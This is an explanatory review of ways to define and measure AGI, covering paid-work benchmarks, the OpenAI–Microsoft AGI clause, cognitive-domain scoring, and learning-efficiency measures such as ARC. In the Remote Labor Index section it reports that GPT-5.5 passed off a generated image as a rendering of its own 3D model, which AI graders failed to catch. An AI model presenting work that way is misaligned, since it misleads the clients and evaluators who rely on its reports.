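Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham note that evaluators had to be able to judge the finished work by looking or listening, which skews the sample toward multimedia. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists 23 of Upwork's 64 categories as covered.

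Human grading is expensive, but AI graders are not yet a good substitute. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and calibrated it on older models, where its scores matched those of human graders. The AI grader then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human graders found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A grader could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which is one of the skills AI systems lack.

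### Tests with messier or longer work

Newer tests are designed to be less tidy. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes experts about two hours. The AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files and material from unrelated projects, and an AI grader checks its answer against a list of required facts. Brand and Burnham report that the best score in February 2026 was 30%. The test covers only three professions. Its creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so 30% may understate how well AI does ordinary work in those professions.

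AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests AI models on business workflows. According to a post that eChai Ventures reproduced, no model had scored above 40% until GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September 2026. Astra scored 69% on a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). These tests leave out most of what a professional does between workflows, such as deciding which workflow the business needs.

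Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, which tests models on projects that would take several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although its presentation got worse. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, rank competitors by their results against one another. Without human players in the ranking, they can't show whether either model is better than people.

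### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but could do only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the AI with a professional on paid work.

The length of the work is unlikely to explain much of the gap, though it is the most obvious difference. A freelance project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task on average, so more can go wrong, and win rates on GDPval did fall as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that models were about as likely to succeed on long projects in the Remote Labor Index as on short ones. They could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that a skilled professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

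The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that typically produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are for work such as animations, 3D models and floor plans. Doing these well requires an AI to operate graphical software and notice when the result looks wrong. The successes in the index's first round included written reports and code for interactive charts, which are much closer to the work in GDPval.

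The software around the model also affects results. Early systems in the Remote Labor Index had only an hour per project and few relevant programs. Even after improvements, they ran on Linux, which does not support Photoshop or the popular design program Fusion 360, so they had to use weaker alternatives. The effect is clearer on AutomationBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in Zapier's test and 69% in Artificial Analysis's version.

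A model's working style can affect its score. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's adapted version of GDPval, despite doing better on most of the firm's other tests. Astra took 24 steps per task, while Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it put less work into each task.

Neither 85% nor 6% is an estimate of how much paid work AI can do. To produce one, researchers would have to sample all kinds of work and weight the results by hours or wages. Brand and Burnham expect AI with higher scores on these tests to be more useful. But they think that even AI with near-perfect scores would change jobs rather than eliminate them, with professionals spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

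### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and later raised its total commitment to $13 billion, in return for exclusive commercial rights and a share of revenue. Huxiu describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Investors could profit from what came before AGI, but the clause was meant to keep AGI itself from becoming one company's property, because OpenAI's charter promised that AGI would benefit everyone.

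According to Huxiu, the contract did not define AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to declare it and a reason to. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial trigger that would end the exclusive rights once the technology could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is attractive for a contract because accountants can check it, but it is a poor measure of breadth. A narrow product without competitors could earn $100 billion, and a system that outperformed people at most work might earn very little if several rivals sold something equally good.

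When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Microsoft that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have had to decide which work to count and how. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and the process remained in place. In April they replaced both with fixed dates. Microsoft's license now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

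Huxiu does not infer a motive from this sequence, and companies revise contracts for many reasons. But whether OpenAI had reached AGI mattered a great deal under the old contract, and the change made it matter less. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. About a week earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite there. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said the company was 80% of the way.

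### Value, intelligence and adoption

One objection to the economic standard is that the economic value of work does not measure the intelligence it requires. Wages depend on how many people can do a job, who is allowed to do it, and how well they can bargain. A lawyer who earns four times as much as a care aide does not need four times the intelligence. A machine can also take over valuable work without being intelligent, as the electronic calculator did when it replaced people who did arithmetic for a living.

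Mazeika and colleagues use the calculator to defend tests of paid work. The people it replaced could learn other jobs, which the calculator could not do. An AI that could do *all* current remote work, without special preparation for the tasks in the test, would probably have many of the general abilities that let people change jobs. This argument seems right if a single system does all the work, but it is much weaker for a collection of specialized programs, which is why Nilsson asked for systems that can learn. Success at paid work is therefore better as evidence of general intelligence than as a definition of it.

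A different objection is that automation depends on law and cost as well as ability. METR says AGI's effect on jobs will depend partly on regulation and the speed of adoption. If a country allowed only licensed humans to give legal advice, the number of human lawyers would be poor evidence of how well AI could do their work. Employment figures are ambiguous for the same reason. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey that found companies using AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected.

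Researchers can test an AI's ability without waiting for anyone to deploy it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they designed GDPval to measure what AI can do before it is widely adopted. For example, a professional can grade an AI's legal memo even where the law would forbid a client to rely on it.

Cost is harder to set aside, because someone has to check the work. Counting only the time and money GPT-5 used, it was 90 times faster than the experts on GDPval and 474 times cheaper. Margondai and colleagues rightly complain that such figures leave out the human labor of checking. The GDPval paper also gives a more realistic calculation, in which an expert reviews the model's first attempt and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The advantage then shrinks to 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper.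 A "highly autonomous" system would need to be reliable enough to make most of that checking unnecessary.

The reply also works only for tasks that researchers can separate from the rest of a job. Existing tests leave out clients, colleagues and slow results largely because these are hard to reproduce outside a real business. Testing an AI on a whole job can reveal different weaknesses. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

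## Parity with people in every cognitive domain

Supporters of domain parity list the broad kinds of mental ability that people have, test each one separately, and require an AGI to match people in all of them. Tests of paid work, by contrast, usually record a failure without identifying the weakness behind it. For example, an AI that falls behind on a shop's rent may have forgotten the bill, planned badly or trusted its own faulty accounts.

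The best-known version of this standard is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which lists ten abilities. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, contrasts this list with the vaguer requirement that an AGI handle "a wide range" of tasks. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different list of ten and a more demanding way of comparing machines with people.

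### Where the list of abilities comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues say an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", which correspond to breadth and depth. To test for this, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Most major human intelligence tests already follow this theory, so the researchers could borrow kinds of tasks that psychologists have used for decades.

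The theory rests on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many different tests to a large group of people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but vocabulary is a weaker guide to how well someone can rotate shapes in the mind. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce this pattern. In the basic model, person $i$'s score on test $j$ is

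$$x_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the person's standing on factor $k$, the loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how much test $j$ depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck. If the scores and factors are on a standard scale and the factors are independent, the correlation between tests $j$ and $m$ is

$$r_{jm} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\lambda_{mk}$$

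Suppose two vocabulary tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a verbal factor and depend on no other factor. They would correlate at 0.56. A shape-rotation test with a loading of 0.1 on the verbal factor and 0.8 on a spatial one would correlate with the first vocabulary test at only 0.08. In practice, researchers start with the correlations, estimate the loadings, and then decide what ability each factor represents.

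Real factors are correlated, because people who are strong in one ability tend to be above average in others. Researchers can therefore run the same analysis on the factors themselves. In CHC theory this produces a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems below it, and many narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also point readers to its critics. One of their co-authors, Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory.

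### Ten domains at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues assign 10 points to each of their ten domains, and a total of 100 signifies AGI. No domain can earn more than 10, even if a system is superhuman at mathematics, so a system reaches 100 only with full marks in all of them. Below 100, strengths in some domains offset weaknesses in others, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

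They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of the points for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most images, half of the tasks that combine senses |
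| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, part of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

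The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58. Either way, GPT-5 had full marks in only two of the ten domains. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain was in speed or in the two domains of long-term memory.

The pass marks for these scores vary by task. Science is worth 2 of the points for general knowledge. A model earns 1 point if it can get the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take, and both points if it can do so in two of those subjects. A model can therefore get full marks for science without any knowledge of biology.

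Induction, worth 4 points, is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and finds the missing piece. The model gets the puzzles both as images and as verbal descriptions. In each format it earns nothing below the 50th human percentile, 1 point from the 50th to just under the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th up. Adaptation is worth 1 point and uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The model sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes without warning. It passes with fewer than 15 errors.

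Some of these marks are stricter than others. A model only has to match the typical well-educated adult on the tests of fluency, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. The top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take it, and full marks for induction require reaching the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that someone who scored 100 would therefore have mastered every area they test, which is far more than a college degree implies.

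### The zero for long-term memory storage

To test long-term storage, evaluators give the model something to remember, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or an invented cipher. After the model has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth for some tasks, they open a new session with internet search and other external tools switched off and ask about the story or the number.

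GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero because of how their developers deploy them. Training sets a model's internal weights, and ordinary conversation doesn't change them. A model can use a story while the text is in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, but a new session starts without that text. Any model with fixed weights and no outside store of information would score zero here, however capable it was otherwise, which is why the improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not raise the score.

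Hendrycks and colleagues suggest addressing this weakness with a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience. They regard very long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide the weakness, although others would count them as part of the system.

GPT-5 lost more points on images and sounds than on storage, which has received the most attention. Storage accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. The model lost 6 points in visual processing and 4 in auditory processing, and the 6 points it lost in working memory were all for tasks with pictures, sounds or a mixture of senses.

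### Scores for newer models

The definition's official page, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a model released in 2026, so the score of 57 is for a system now more than a year old.

The best models of late 2026 would probably score above zero on at least one test where GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their test of adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles on which GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person. Passing the adaptation test would add 1 point. Large gains would have to come from better performance on visual and auditory tasks, fewer invented facts, faster responses, or a way to remember.

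Any new total would also depend on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks rather than a dataset, and they expect different people to issue their own scores using the best tests available. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated when models master a particular benchmark. But some tasks come with examples and no pass mark, and the paper's two sets of Raven's puzzles are private. An outsider scoring GPT-6 Astra could not be sure of applying the same standard that produced the 57.

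### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues built their list from a wider range of evidence, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. For example, if a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two are probably separate. Burnell and colleagues call their ten domains faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the basic ones.

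They require breadth across all ten because they expect a serious weakness in any one to leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a hypothesis, and they call for research to test it.

Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Evaluators give it many tasks for each faculty, chosen to isolate particular abilities. The tasks should be held out, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard, and the formats should vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score artificially.
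2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

If a sample has $n$ people, and $h_{id}$ and $s_d$ are the scores of person $i$ and the system on faculty $d$, then the system's percentile is

$$P_d = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of people with } h_{id} < s_d}{n}$$

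The profile lists all ten values of $P_d$ without combining them into a total. Burnell and colleagues say a system below the 50th percentile in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. They expect a system above the 50th percentile in all ten to do well in many real-world settings, but they do not specify which profile would amount to AGI.

The method would give a percentile showing how GPT-5 compares with people in mathematics, while its 10 for mathematics in the 100-point score means only that it passed every threshold, whether narrowly or by a huge margin. But the method requires a large human study for every task, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues can often use exams and published benchmarks that already have human results.

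Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report uncertainty, because a model may give very different answers when it gets the same task twice, and a test may measure something other than the intended faculty. There is no settled way to combine the tasks within a faculty. Evaluators could simply aggregate the scores, or use a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and the ability of each person and system.

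### What the contest produced

When they published the framework, Burnell and colleagues judged that existing tests were not good enough to apply it. Many were public, so models might have trained on them, and the tests covered several faculties poorly. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition website, therefore held a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced that entries were due by April 16, 2026, and results on June 1.

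One entry in the executive-functions track shows how such a test can work. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asked models to assign employees to shifts under a set of constraints. Standard optimization software can compute the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a simple pass or fail. The problems range from 105 slots to 3,360. These were the results of the four leading models:

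| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Across the models Lothian tested, the mean score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones. A test with only small problems would have made planning look nearly solved. But the scores compare models with the best possible schedule, not with people. Few people could produce an optimal schedule for 3,360 slots by hand, so a score of 53.8 might be far above the human level or below it.

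Two entrants won a prize in the same track with Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes a game in which the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. Partway through, the goal changes. The model Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake but that it had to finish what it had started, and it missed its chance to recover. The other games are battles with hidden rules. All five people who tried these battles found them easy. Five people are enough to show that a game is not very hard for humans, but far too few to establish percentiles.

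Less information is available about the four grand prizes, worth $25,000 each. According to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade blog nocode.tech, one went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. The piece also reports complaints that AI had written another winning entry. That entry's test might still be sound even if AI wrote it, but the complaints illustrate why Burnell and colleagues wanted independent checks.

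The contest added tests for some neglected cognitive abilities, but two of the known entries lack the human data needed for a profile. The original paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real system since.

### The two lists compared

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Closest faculties in Burnell and colleagues | Main difference in Burnell and colleagues |
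|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | Knowledge of the world is a kind of memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | Understanding text and producing it are separate |
| Mathematics | Memory, reasoning, problem solving | Mathematics has no faculty of its own |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, executive functions, social cognition | Planning belongs to executive functions, and understanding other minds to social cognition |
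| Working memory | Memory, attention | Short-term and long-term memory share one faculty |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory | Acquiring information and keeping it are separate |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory, executive functions | Producing many different ideas is a sign of flexibility |
| Visual processing | Perception, generation | Direct image generation is an ability that people lack |
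| Auditory processing | Perception, generation | Hearing and speaking are separate |
| Speed | None | Evaluators should measure speed across all ten faculties |

Hendrycks and colleagues list no separate domain for metacognition or social skills. Their test for invented facts touches on metacognition, and other domains include some social skills. Common-sense questions cover some empathy, vision includes recognizing facial expressions, and on-the-spot reasoning includes inferring what other people believe. A system with poor social skills would therefore lose a few points in several domains, while the other framework would show the weakness as one low percentile.

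Hendrycks and colleagues score general knowledge and long-term memory storage separately, and GPT-5 received 9 for the first and 0 for the second. Burnell and colleagues include both kinds of task in a single faculty, memory. If evaluators averaged the tasks within that faculty, a model with encyclopedic knowledge but no memory of last week might still score above the human median. Testing learning as a separate faculty would reveal part of this problem, but perhaps not all of it, because a system can learn something during a session and lose it afterwards.

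The tests also differ on image generation. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 points for generating pictures and short videos because they treat the output as a stand-in for imagination. Most people would need tools to produce anything comparable. Burnell and colleagues class direct image generation, like lidar (laser-based distance sensing), as an ability that machines have and humans don't. A system that couldn't generate images would fall short of 100 on the first test but could still match people in every faculty on the second.

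### Gaps that task counts can hide

With a list of domains, evaluators must look at abilities that popular tests neglect. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) sorts the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by the abilities they require, using a three-level scale from earlier research. The lowest level covers abilities that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language. The middle level covers abilities where AI has made partial progress, such as planning. The highest covers abilities that researchers have rarely explored in AI, such as cognitive flexibility, social reasoning and lifelong learning.

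Almost all of the 37 benchmarks reached only the middle level. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have unfamiliar rules, and a test in which models help customers. If a task-range standard used these benchmarks as its tasks, a model could reach human level on nearly all of them without being capable of lifelong learning. Adding more mathematics and coding tests would increase the number of tasks without making that missing ability easier to see.

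The survey is partly circular, since it finds few tests for abilities that the scale defines as rarely explored. It also relied on GPT-5.2 to do the sorting, though Mineault and colleagues repeated this 50 times to check that the results were stable. But anyone can check the basic observation without the scale by looking through a company's launch documents for a test of what a model remembers after a week.

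Mineault and colleagues also give an example of what a domain label can add. They asked three leading models, ten times each, to write a web app with three chess puzzles in which the player must deliver checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of competent code for a board with movable pieces, but they often set up invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. In a separate session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept repeating the approach despite feedback and never checked the positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

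This counts as one failure on a list of coding tasks, but Mineault and colleagues attribute it to poor metacognition, because the model didn't recognize its weakness, and poor flexibility, because it didn't change its method. If they are right, the same model should make similar mistakes in work unrelated to chess. The example alone can't show that they are right, because the model might simply be bad at picturing a chessboard. Only separate tests of self-monitoring could distinguish between the two explanations.

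They find a larger pattern in the length of tasks that models can finish. Let $t_{50}$ be the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time, and $t_{80}$ the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, $t_{50}$ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. If a model had the same risk $\lambda$ of a fatal error in every minute, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would be $e^{-\lambda t}$, and

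$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

A lower ratio means that success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. The ratio has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4, and it hardly changed while $t_{50}$ grew 240-fold. For people it is about 0.04. Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference largely to people's ability to notice and repair mistakes, an ability that a rising count of completed tasks would not measure.

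This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Combining people of different skill would lower the human ratio even if nobody corrected any mistakes, because the people who can do long tasks would keep succeeding at lengths where others fail. The gap may also be closing, since GPT-6 Astra's reported figures of 70 minutes and 12 hours give a ratio of about 0.1, although they come from a broader measure of work.

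Domain scores can also hide gaps. For example, a model can earn science points without knowing any biology. High scores can also mask unreliability, because a model that occasionally fails in every domain at tasks it can do could still look strong in all ten. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that tests reliability. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it contains 544 simple prompts and measures whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time.

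### Whether human tests measure the same ability in a machine

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on Raven's puzzles, for example, will probably do well on many other tests of thinking. A machine with the same score may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, or may solve them in a way that is useless for anything else, so its score may not predict how well it would do on other tests.

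GPT-4 earned no credit for recognizing letters and spotting what is missing from a word, but full credit for writing essays. A person with that combination would be very unusual. GPT-4 has it because it receives text in chunks called tokens, which often span several letters. Burnell and colleagues treat this direct intake of text as a form of perception without an exact human equivalent, and they cite difficulties with spelling as one of its flaws.

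Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not appear as a factor, however essential it was. AI systems also may not differ from one another in the same ways people do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the abilities of AI systems correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in their initial training. This suggests that a single cause raises many scores at once, which is not evidence that AI abilities divide into ten human-like domains.

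Hendrycks and colleagues concede that success on tests such as Raven's puzzles may not predict a machine's other abilities, and they treat the puzzles only as a measure of abstract reasoning. They cite this uncertainty as their reason for weighting every domain equally, while accepting that other weights could be reasonable. This removes much of what made the human tests attractive. Without the correlations between abilities, a total of 57 summarizes performance on selected tasks, and its value depends on how well those tasks cover each domain.

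Their answer to the problem of training on the test is more convincing. They want evaluators to rephrase questions and add similar new ones, and they usually treat a high score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for credit. These checks can catch a model that has memorized answers, but they are less effective at catching one that has learned a narrow trick that works on every puzzle of the same type.

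Burnell and colleagues answer that evaluators should care about what a system can do, not how it does it. By this standard, a machine has the ability that matters if it can use information from last month as well as a person can. This seems right as a definition of parity, but a few dozen tasks have to represent everything memory allows a person to do, and success on those tasks may not carry over to the rest. Testing in several formats reduces that risk, which Burnell and colleagues list among the sources of uncertainty that evaluators must report.

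Results from 2026 give some reason for caution. In Lothian's test, Gemma 4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 20 points on medium-sized schedules but lost to it by 8 points on large ones. If both sizes measured a single ability to plan, the models' ranking should have been more stable. Large schedules may also test whether a model can produce a very long answer without mistakes. The Claude models that nearly always wrote sensible answers about everyday dangers did much worse when they had to respond to the same situations by controlling a simulated robot.

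Even the prize-winning zxsimon has doubts about test scores, which depend on the prompt as well as on the model's ability. A low score may reflect only a poor prompt. In some of the battle games, models did worse when they reasoned at greater length, because they kept reconsidering a choice that was already working. A fair test would cover many prompts and situations, which Turn Bench did not do. zxsimon points out that psychologists have decades of research connecting human test scores with success at work, but little comparable evidence exists for language models.

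## The ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

Some researchers think a fixed list of tasks measures the wrong thing, because it shows what a system can already do, while much of human generality is the ability to learn what one can't yet do. A bright ten-year-old would fail nearly every task in GDPval but could grow up to do many of them. A program with a prepared solution to every task in GDPval would pass, but might be unable to do the new work if its employer opened another line of business. On this view, breadth lies in what a system can learn, so no fixed list can establish it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that learning efficiency and task performance are different quantities, so a system can meet one standard and fail the other even when nobody disputes the test results.

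### Universal intelligence

Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter tried to do without a list in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed dozens of earlier definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a maze, a market or an opponent at chess. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to find out by acting. Its universal intelligence is

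$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has seen so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
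- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The set $E$ is infinite, so equal weights would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

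Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other with 10 bits. (Real programs are longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.6 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one, and Agent B earns 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one:

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.6}{8} + 0 = 0.0750 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.0635$$

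Agent A scores higher overall even though it is useless in the complex environment. A perfect score in the complex environment adds no more to the total than an extra 0.008 in the simple one. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, but their combined weight shrinks toward zero as complexity rises. An agent could therefore score highly without being able to cope with anything as complex as a hospital.

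Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of $K(\mu)$, a tester would have to check that no shorter program simulates the same environment. Some shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every program that does. A tester who finds a short program that simulates the environment therefore knows only that the complexity is no greater than that program's length.

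A task's complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Chess takes many lines to describe in most languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in command for chess. For this reason, Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is "entirely subjective." A tester who abandons the list of tasks must still choose a language, which determines how much each task counts.

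Practical versions use a sample of environments. The AGI Society lists one of them, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, among the proposed tests of AGI. The test generates interactive environments automatically and allows for agents that work at very different speeds.

### Skill and what it cost to acquire

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A system's skill at a task does not reveal its intelligence, in his view, unless one also knows what the system started with and how much it practiced. His formula is long, but each task contributes roughly

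$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the knowledge that designers or evolution built in. Experience is the information the system gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system has already encountered. A system's intelligence is the average over a chosen scope of tasks.

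Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game, each starting with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990. If the difficulty is equal, the denominators in Chollet's formula are 20 and 1,000, so the first system is 50 times as efficient. The real gap would probably be larger, because the test will hold fewer surprises for the system with 990 units of practice. Chollet defined these quantities with program lengths similar to those of Legg and Hutter, so his formula is also uncomputable and serves as a guide to designing tests.

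It also explains why he thinks a system could pass any list of tasks known in advance. Suppose the list has 1,000 tasks. The developers can write a program for each one, or generate millions of practice examples and train the system on them. With enough data and computing power, they can bring the system to almost any level of skill at all 1,000 tasks without making it any better at learning task 1,001. A longer list takes more resources but doesn't change the argument. The developers have done most of the adapting, so the result reflects their intelligence more than the system's.

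This is a strong argument about evidence, but it doesn't show that a heavily trained system can't learn. Practice at thousands of different tasks might be a good way to produce a system that picks up new ones quickly. A client with an ordinary contract dispute also has little reason to care whether an AI lawyer learned contract law efficiently. Chollet's distinction matters most for work that nobody anticipated during training.

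### From grid puzzles to games

Along with his paper, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In a simple invented example, loose blue squares fall until they land on a red line. The test-taker gets a new grid and must produce its partner, with every cell correct. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

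Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with about the same prior knowledge.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition that uses these tests, says the designers want every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". But most people can't solve every puzzle. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten assigned workers solved it.

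Machines made slow progress at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition among 913 teams solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without first reasoning at length did poorly. In 2024, a competition team reached 53.5% with a model that adjusted its own weights during the test. That December, Chollet reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% using far more computing power.

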